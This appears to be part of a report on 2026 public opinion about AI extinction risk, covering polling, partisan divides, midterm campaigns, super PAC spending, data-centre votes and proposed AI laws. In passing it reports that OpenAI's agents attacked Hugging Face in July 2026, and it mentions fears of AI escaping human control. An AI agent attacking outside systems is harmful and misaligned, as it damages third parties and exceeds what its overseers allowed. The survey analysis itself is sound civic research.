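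Cigarette packets provide better evidence of how people respond to repeated warnings over a few weeks. In a trial published in 2016, Noel Brewer and colleagues put either frightening pictures or the usual text warnings on the packets of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. During the trial, 40% of those with pictures tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text. So people can see a frightening message hundreds of times in a month and still respond to it. But every smoker already knew the remedy, and the trial lasted only four weeks, whereas people have heard about nuclear war and climate change for decades.

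Repeated warnings may also lose force when the predicted disaster doesn't happen. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. Residents there had apparently learned to take the warnings less seriously. Extinction warnings usually give no date, but if a campaigner issues several that do and the dates pass without disaster, people will probably stop believing the next one.

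We can't tell from this evidence what ten years of warnings about AI would do. Most of the evidence on messages about extinction comes from people who read or watched something once and answered questions straight away. National polls can track opinion for longer, but they can't easily separate the effects of warnings from those of new products, accidents and job losses. This gap matters more in 2026 than it once did, because much of the public will already have heard the warning several times.

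A better test would randomly assign people to receive frightening messages about AI every month, occasionally or not at all, and follow them for at least a year. Half of each group could also receive a realistic demand, which would help distinguish tiredness from hopelessness. Researchers would need to record who stopped opening the messages, since the most fatigued people would drop out of the results first. A campaign with a large mailing list could run much of this experiment cheaply by varying what it sends, although its subscribers would be more committed than the general public.

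## How many people share the concern, and what has changed their minds

Between 13 September and 13 October 2026, pollsters put the share of Americans worried about extinction from AI at anywhere from a third to nearly three-quarters. They asked different questions, which probably explains the range, since opinion is unlikely to have swung that far in a month.

### What the percentages measure

The most quoted figure comes from *Politico*, which reported that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day" (quoted in Common Dreams). Its pollster, Public First, questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *Politico* added these three groups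 together to get 63%.

The 63% therefore combines people who expect extinction with people who may see it as unlikely but worth insuring against, like a house fire. Without the moderate group, the share falls to 37%. "Moderate" also has no agreed probability, so one person could have meant 2% and another 40%.

In the same poll, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to carry on because of the benefits. Someone who is just tired of new chatbots could choose the first answer, so the 48% don't necessarily all fear extinction.

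Other pollsters worded the question about extinction differently. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked how concerned people were. An Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the *Washington Post* asked how high they thought the risk was, and The Pulse of NH reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Two earlier polls asked how likely extinction was: one by YouGov for Yahoo News, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), and one of 3,008 voters by the magazine The Argument. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has asked Americans for a probability and Britons to name threats unprompted.

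| Question | Source | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | The Express Tribune | September 2026 | 63% |
| Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | SmarterArticles | October 2025 | 53% |
| High risk of human extinction | The Pulse of NH | October 2026 | 33% |
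| Extinction from AI is likely | The Argument | May–June 2026 | About a quarter |
| Probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | Rethink Priorities | Before August 2024 | Median of 15% |
| AI named among three likely causes of extinction (Britain) | Rethink Priorities | July–August 2024 | 9% |

The question about concern is the easiest to say yes to, because a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think has a 1% chance of happening. The word "potentially" makes it even easier to agree. Only 38% told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned.

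The results of the two polls on the size of the risk are closer than their headlines suggest. In *Politico*'s poll, 37% chose one of the top two answers, and a month later 33% told Ipsos that the risk was high. Ipsos recruits its panel by random sampling, so its figure is somewhat more reliable than those from ordinary online panels. About a third of Americans therefore seem to regard extinction from AI as a serious danger, and perhaps another quarter think it possible enough to worry about.

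People in that third may be imagining different disasters. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Ipsos also asked about four other risks, and more people rated each of them as high, led by hacking of secure computer systems (73%) and the loss of many jobs (65%).

Americans' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about 15%, but the most common answer was only about 1%. Many people think extinction from AI is very unlikely, while about half put the probability at about 15% or higher, so the median alone doesn't show how much people disagree.

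### What people in Britain name unprompted

Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Climate change came up most often (58%), then nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and asteroids or other cosmic events (25%). Only 9% named AI, about the same as natural disasters. The Existential Risk Observatory had asked the same kind of question and found that 7% named AI in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

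When YouGov gave Britons a list of threats in 2023, 17% chose AI or robots, almost twice the share who named them unprompted in Rethink Priorities' survey. AI did better on the list even though people chose fewer threats from it than they wrote down unprompted, and a much smaller share chose climate change (38%) than wrote it down. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find extinction from AI plausible only once somebody mentions it. They may also have thought of it already but kept quiet for fear of sounding silly, in which case seeing it on a pollster's list would make it feel acceptable to choose.

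A poll that asks about AI and extinction in the same sentence can't show how many people had already connected the two. An unprompted question is a better guide to whether a warning has reached people, but an answer from 2024 is now badly out of date. King's College London's British survey of May 2026 was about jobs and the economy, and most polling on extinction since the summer has been American.

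### Is the issue becoming partisan?

In 2023, conservatives and liberals in the United States were about equally concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026, liberals had become much more worried, while conservatives had not, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov found a smaller gap between the parties in a separate March 2026 survey about technology in general.

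| Question | Left | Right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 (YouGov) | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2026 (YouGov) | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| Concerned about a technology ending humanity, March 2026 (YouGov) | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 |
| At least a moderate risk from AI, September 2026 (The Express Tribune) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
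| High risk of extinction from AI, October 2026 (The Pulse of NH) | 40% of Democrats | 24% of Republicans | 16 |

The gap opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives were about as worried at the end as at the start. For campaigners, that is better than a conservative backlash. But comparing only the first and last years can hide changes in between. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that in a late 2024 survey, only 36% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. If that sample was typical, concern fell after the warnings of 2023 and then recovered, and conservatives may have changed their minds twice.

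The people most worried about AI also come from both political camps. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the *Politico* results by 2024 vote, and 17% of both Harris and Trump voters thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. Harris voters were more likely to choose the next answer down, a significant risk (26%, compared with 17% of Trump voters).

General unease about AI used to be more common among Republicans, who from 2021 were more likely than Democrats to say that AI's growing role in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%, as Pew reported in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Democrats had therefore started to catch up a year before the events of summer 2026.

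Democrats may since have become more concerned than Republicans. In late July, YouGov found that 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), put the shares at about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. The overall figures in the two polls were almost identical, at 63% and 64%. Because pollsters word questions and choose samples differently, this is only a hint that the gap between the parties has grown.

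The parties still agree more about what to do. In the Ipsos poll, 54% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Trump voters in the *Politico* poll preferred a pause to continued development by 44% to 40%, even though Trump has dismissed the warnings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a poll taken from 16 to 18 September, reports that opinions did not closely follow party lines and that most people wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

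Republicans are divided over Trump's handling of AI. Among those who identify with his MAGA movement, 80% approved, but other Republicans split 49% to 50%. About half of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted neither party on AI, while 26% trusted the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. The two parties had been roughly level in April.

The fear of extinction has become more partisan. Support for rules has not yet split in the same way, though it could. Kahan's nanotechnology experiments suggest that people take cues from whoever seems to share their values, so a Republican who hears the warning mainly from Democrats has a reason to discount it. Battiston and colleagues' warning that politicising AI makes people less willing to act is more relevant now than in 2023.

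### Where people rank AI

In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey of June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. The closest later measure is The Argument's poll of American voters from May and June 2026. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues, although about a quarter thought extinction from AI was likely. So at least three in four of the voters who thought extinction was likely did not put AI among their top two.

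This may be rational, because a voter can think extinction is likely and also think that no candidate can prevent it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press, brought up *The Terminator*, but his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

Gallup surveyed 1,057 registered voters by telephone from 1 to 19 October, after the September warnings. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) puts the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran at the top of the list. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reports that 50% called the economy extremely important, 50% healthcare and 47% the war in Iran. AI was not among the top issues, but Gallup had people rate each issue separately, which is a weaker test of salience than asking for their top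 two.

AI seems to rank much higher in another survey, Chapman University's annual survey of what Americans fear. In 2026, the fear that AI would harm the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and the fear that it would harm the economy ranked seventh. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) presents this as the first time fears about AI have reached the top ten.

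The Greek news site Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* explains that Chapman's researchers first included questions specifically about AI in 2026, so these fears had no earlier rank and the result does not show a sudden rise. The survey also took place in April. It measured each fear separately, so it too shows concern rather than salience. Neither of the two fears in the top ten was about extinction.

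The Seismic finding therefore still seems to hold in the United States, though the best evidence for it comes from before July. AI may matter more to voters as part of other issues. In Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, seven in ten people opposed an AI data centre near them and 48% opposed it strongly, which is unusually intense feeling about a type of building. Someone who votes against a candidate over a data centre is voting on AI, whatever they think about superintelligence. (Exit polls and surveys in contested states bear on that more directly.)

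### The summer and autumn of 2026

Several events within about two months could have made people more afraid of extinction. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. His former colleague Evan Hubinger then estimated the risk at above 10% within a decade. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for the industry to coordinate its pace. Employees of AI companies also made their case in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

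The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports one of the few polls with the same question before and after the September warnings. Ipsos, polling for Reuters, found that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society was 36% in August and 39% in September.

| Date (2026) | Event | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May–3 June | | The Argument: about a quarter think extinction likely |
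| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 25–27 July | | YouGov: 63% say AI is advancing too quickly |
| August | OpenAI and the evaluation group METR publish reports on the attack | Reuters/Ipsos: 36% see a negative effect on society |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay | |
| 13–15 September | | *Politico*: 63% see at least a moderate risk to humanity |
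| 17–20 September | | Reuters/Ipsos: 39% see a negative effect on society |
| 9–13 October | | ABC/*Washington Post*/Ipsos: 33% see a high risk of extinction |

The change in the Reuters poll was small. The September sample had 1,277 people, and if the August sample was about the same size, a difference of up to four points could easily be chance. Quinnipiac also found little change between March and September in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was 53% in September.

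Much of the unease about AI predates the summer. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), based on a June survey, found that general concern and worry about jobs were already rising. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers fear technology will make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

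Opinion about extinction in particular may have changed more, but the polls can't show whether it did. In June, a quarter of voters told The Argument that extinction was likely, and in October, a third of adults told Ipsos that the risk was high. That looks like a rise, but the two polls asked different questions of different groups. News editors tend to commission polls on extinction when it is in the news, so they have no figures from other times to compare the results with.

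### Why timing can't identify the cause

Public First began its interviews the day after Amodei's essay and five days after Coxon's resignation. A news report about Coxon might explain why he thought AI could kill everyone, mention the Hugging Face attack and quote Amodei. A reader who became more worried that week could have been responding to the argument, the attack or the seniority of the people speaking, and may not know which.

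The attack alone probably did not change many minds at first, because most people in Engagious's summer focus groups had not heard of it. It may have mattered mainly as evidence people could cite in September.

The calls for a slowdown reached far more people, with 69% of those in the Reuters poll saying they had followed the news about them. But 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so executives are unlikely to persuade people, even though about half of those in the *Politico* poll thought the executives believed their own warnings. A researcher who gives up a job may be more convincing, but no poll seems to have compared the two.

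Anger about other AI issues could also have raised the figures. Someone who is furious about a data centre or a lost job may tell a pollster that AI poses a high risk of extinction to express their opposition to AI. Common Dreams cites Associated Press polling that found the share of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in 2026. If such anger affects answers about extinction, the share of people reporting a high risk would rise even if nobody had heard an argument about superintelligence.

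Researchers could separate these explanations by telling randomly chosen groups about the attack, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay or a local data-centre dispute, then asking every group the same question about extinction. Interviewing the same people every month would also help by showing who had changed their mind and what they had heard since the last interview.

For now, the difference between liberals and conservatives is better evidence of what changed people's minds than the dates are. An attack on Hugging Face or a sound argument about superintelligence should worry people of any politics, yet only liberals ended up more worried than they were in 2023. This suggests that part of the increase came from something that affected liberals more, such as anger about the environment or distrust of Trump's support for the industry. The evidence is weaker if conservative concern really did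 fall after 2023 and then recover, because the same events could then have frightened both sides.

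## Whether concern turns into votes and laws

In May 2022 Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had worked on AI policy, sought the Democratic nomination for a new congressional district in Oregon. His main backer was Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he wanted to prevent the next pandemic. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Protect Our Future spent more than $10 million on Flynn, and a committee allied with House Democratic leaders added about $1 million.

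Flynn told voters that he would work to prevent another pandemic. Much of the television advertising was instead about his life, including a childhood in poverty and a flood that left his family homeless. Extinction from AI barely came up. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 37% of the vote. Flynn came second with about 18%, or about 13,000 votes, which means Protect Our Future spent more than $750 per vote.

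Flynn had lived away from Oregon for years, while Salinas had a record there and local endorsements. Reporters kept asking why a billionaire in the Bahamas cared so much about the district, and Flynn's rivals jointly condemned the party committee for taking sides. Nobody surveyed voters well enough to say which of these mattered most. Few voters heard a warning about extinction, so the result can't be read as a rejection of one, but the campaign showed that a donor's money can draw more attention than the donor's cause.

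### Two networks and their win rates

Four years later, two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Public First wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic and its allies. (It is not the polling firm that worked for *Politico*.) Leading the Future wants lighter, national rules, and its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled.

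Those are win rates of 59% and 85%, but the network with the higher rate was not necessarily more persuasive. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help and the other eight each had a 40% chance. These numbers are invented, but the expected number of wins would then be

40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.40 = 41.2,

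even if its money had no effect on any voter. To measure persuasion, somebody would have to know how the same candidates would have done without the money.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. Giving small sums to near-certain winners can earn their goodwill and improve the donor's record of backing winners. But the goodwill is not guaranteed. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

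White also looked at competitive races, which are a better test. The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money lost nine of the 12 that had been called by the morning after the election. But more than $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side was cryptocurrency money in a single Senate race in Ohio. White's list of defeats also includes an Alabama Republican whom Public First had supported in his primary, so the list can't show which side of the AI argument voters preferred.

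The industry's clearest failure was in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans lost races across the country that night, so the nickname may not have decided this one.

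### Bores, Wiener and Rutinel

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to have safety plans and report serious incidents. In June he ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, groups that favour strict rules spent $19 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Some attack advertisements were about his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than AI safety.

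Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI regulation, so the result was hardly a vote against it. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. He also had $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech Lasher spoke about present harms, telling the AI companies that he would not take cues from them on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment".

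Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports such rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him. If so, the attacks made him well known, though the $19 million spent on his behalf presumably helped too. Calvin also has an interest in making the other side's spending look ineffective.

Scott Wiener wrote the Californian bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed in 2024 and the frontier AI law that followed it. He won a House seat in San Francisco with help from Public First. The city is safely Democratic, and Wiener had spent years in the state senate working on housing and many other issues, so it is unclear from his victory how many people voted for him because of AI.

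Manny Rutinel's race in Colorado was a harder test, because he had to defeat a sitting Republican. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that he made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign. Public First spent $600,000 against his opponent, and another super PAC had spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary. However, the Colorado law he helped write in 2024 mainly concerns discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Rutinel was the only one of the three candidates known for AI laws to take a seat from the other party, and his law had the least to do with extinction.

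### Data centres on the ballot

Other Democrats campaigned on the data centres that house AI. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's advertisements called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", and his billboards sent drivers to a website blaming Husted for the state's 226 data centres. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) quotes an internal Republican memo that called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium. Governor Greg Abbott, who had once welcomed the industry, had said the state would stop issuing permits for data centres, but Hinojosa called this a pause "in name only". Brown and Hinojosa both won.

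Campaigners can use data centres to raise several grievances at once. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says the centres represent people's fear of losing their jobs, rising energy prices and the "corruption" of the technology industry, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. He does not include extinction among these concerns.

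Candidates did occasionally mention extinction. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that the AI they are creating could cause human extinction. He reminded voters of the danger, but his target was rich men who plan to save themselves. No researcher seems to have counted how many advertisements mentioned extinction. In the best-documented races, though, candidates talked far more about data centres, bills, jobs, children and the industry's money.

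Voters also approved restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Bans won 77% of the vote in conservative Edgewater, Florida, and 82% in liberal Alhambra, California. The only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where work on a data centre had already begun. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) reports that local leaders there argued that restrictions would cost the town revenue.

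These votes are the best evidence that worry about AI can become law. People supported the measures without having to choose a party, and the restrictions apply to a particular place. But a voter in Edgewater could object to living beside the machines and still want AI to advance as fast as possible.

### What exit polls can show about motives

In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor. Nazzaro and Frazin refer only to data centres in their account of the poll, whereas Truthout says that data centres and AI mattered to the combined 56%. In either case, the figure does not measure fear of extinction.

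The month before the election, Data for Progress and Guardrails Action surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. According to Common Dreams (2026), about three in five agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. Guardrails Action campaigns for AI regulation, and the words "could eventually" make the statement easy to agree with, as "potentially" did in Quinnipiac's question.

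Two surveys earlier in the year asked voters to choose between issues. Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports a national survey, and Puck's *IMPACT HOUSE BATTLEGROUND ISSUES POLL MAY 2026* (2026) covers contested House districts. The table quotes the wording where it is known.

| Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How much data centres mattered to the vote for Congress (November) | 23% crucial, 33% major | Nazzaro and Frazin |
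| A new data centre in the voter's community (November) | 76% opposed | Nazzaro and Frazin |
| Whether AI will do society more harm or good (November) | Two-thirds said harm | NDTV Profit |
| AI "could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity" (October) | Agreed: Iowa 65%, Michigan 61%, Ohio 60% | Common Dreams |
| "The biggest issue facing the country today" (June) | AI: 1% first choice, 4% first or second | Puck |
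| "The TWO most important issues" for Congress (May) | AI and new technology: 4% | Puck |

The exit-poll question came closer to measuring concern, while the surveys in May and June measured salience, so the gap between 56% and 4% does not mean that AI became fourteen times as important between spring and November. Roughly nine in ten voters said government corruption was a major factor, according to CBS News (2026), and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When the exit pollsters asked for the single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

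An issue can also be a major factor for voters without changing anyone's vote. Trish reports that about two-thirds of the 56% in the NBC poll were Democrats and one-third were Republicans, or about 37 Democrats and 19 Republicans out of every 100 voters. The exit poll would look the same if they all disliked data centres and voted for the party they would have chosen anyway. This seems to describe many of the Republicans. Most of them opposed a data centre in their area and still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

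Voters also had many other reasons to swing to the Democrats. In a poll of voters in all 50 states, about two-thirds thought Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of those voted for a Democrat for the House (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026). About 40% of voters in the same poll said they were voting to express opposition to Trump (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). The National Memo's *Beyond Midterm's 'Blue Wave,' Voter Perceptions Of Both Parties Are Changing* (2026) estimates that only 6% of Republican voters chose a Democrat, compared with 5% in 2024, and that more of Trump's former voters than Harris's stayed at home. Any effect of data centres may therefore have been on independents or on who voted.

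Better evidence that data centres helped the Democrats comes from a national survey of 1,000 adults in August. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that people who opposed a local data centre were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. The link therefore can't be explained simply by Democrats disliking data centres. But someone angry about electricity prices might turn against both data centres and the president's party, and the survey doesn't show whether people opposed data centres before they decided to vote Democratic.

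The researchers also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. About 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. One person in this group wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale. Fear of superintelligence could account for part of that 13%, but it can't have been a common reason people gave.

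The October survey doesn't show that fear of extinction won votes either. More than half of Republicans in each state agreed that AI could threaten humanity's survival (59% in Iowa, 60% in Michigan and 54% in Ohio). Democrats won all three Senate races, but a belief that most people in both parties share can't by itself explain why one party won. About three-quarters of the voters surveyed said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI companies' super PACs. That might explain why candidates attacked the industry's money, although people are poor at predicting what would change their vote.

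### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On 15 September, Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, invited them and a mixed group of other speakers. Nearly 300 people attended, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

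Sanders warned that AI could surpass human intelligence and escape human control. He hoped Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI development. Bannon wanted to stop the flow of chips and knowledge to China and to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. "We're not doomers," he said. The two men agree that AI companies have too much power, but Bannon's plan would make it harder to get the Chinese cooperation that Sanders's plan depends on.

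Bannon had used more apocalyptic language before. In June 2025, Salon's *Summoning the demon* quoted him calling the heads of AI companies "the four horsemen of the apocalypse" and accusing them of seeking eternal life because they reject the beliefs of the "Judeo-Christian West". Some of his listeners may fear superintelligence for religious reasons that Sanders's supporters don't share. Both groups could still support the same bill, but this difference makes it harder to reach them with one message.

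Sanders has moved towards the extinction argument after starting from concern about jobs. *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* (Bowden) describes him asking on television in December 2025 what people would do "when people have no jobs". By early September 2026 he was proposing to ban superintelligence, on the grounds that humanity's future should not depend on "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", according to *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026). Advocates who start from present concerns hope for this kind of shift, but Sanders is only one senator. His shift may also have other causes, since he had plenty of chances to hear the extinction argument directly and the Hugging Face attack happened between the two statements.

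### Which bills address extinction?

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled their bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). The pause would last until new federal safety rules were in place (Associated Press, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026).

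The ban directly targets the danger that MIRI and ControlAI describe. It could do a lot to reduce the risk if American companies are the most likely to build superintelligence, but it would not bind a company in China, which is why Sanders also wants a treaty. A regulator would also have to decide, before a system was finished, whether it would be superintelligent.

Other bills also address extreme risks. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing, including for loss of control, before releasing them. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has introduced a narrower bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

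| Measure | Main concern | Likely effect on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Local limits on data centres | Water, noise, electricity bills | Small, because companies can build elsewhere |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Electricity bills | None directly |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Discrimination by software | None directly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophes caused by the most powerful models | Some, through safety plans and incident reports |
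| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Loss of control and other extreme dangers | Larger, if officials can stop a release |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence | Largest, if other countries do the same |

The measures that most directly address voters' complaints do the least about extinction. In the week of the Pro-Human Assembly, the House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to shield households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium on AI because he thought it would let China get ahead. Voters do not seem to share his reluctance. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) cites a late-September survey by Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, in which 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

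Local limits on data centres might matter more than the table suggests if enough places adopted them. More than 500 jurisdictions had already approved moratoriums or bans before the midterms. AI companies need enormous amounts of computing power, so a shortage of sites could slow them down and give safety researchers more time. It could also push construction abroad, where American regulators would have less control over it. Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas.

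### What the new Congress could pass

Congress had not passed a law to control frontier AI by the election. Bills that haven't passed by early January 2027 lapse, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. Casar wants the new Democratic majority in the House to put protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" near the top of its agenda, and Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas, according to Miller and colleagues. Hearings could reveal evidence about dangerous systems, but subpoenas don't limit what companies may build.

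Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trump, who has called the warnings a hoax, is unlikely to sign a ban on superintelligence. Supporters therefore need votes from both parties, while opponents only have to block a bill. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman likewise told supporters of regulation to seek "a broad coalition".

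Even if nobody can prove that AI decided any race, the election may still change how politicians vote if they believe it did. The Republican memo on Ohio predicted that if Husted lost and data centres got the blame, politicians across the country would "not go near the next one". Abbott and Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, had already turned against data centres before election day, but both lost anyway.

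Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. If legislators become less afraid of the industry's money, bills about extinction will have a better chance of passing. But a Republican senator who fears becoming the next Husted can reassure voters by supporting cheaper electricity, without taking a position on superintelligence.
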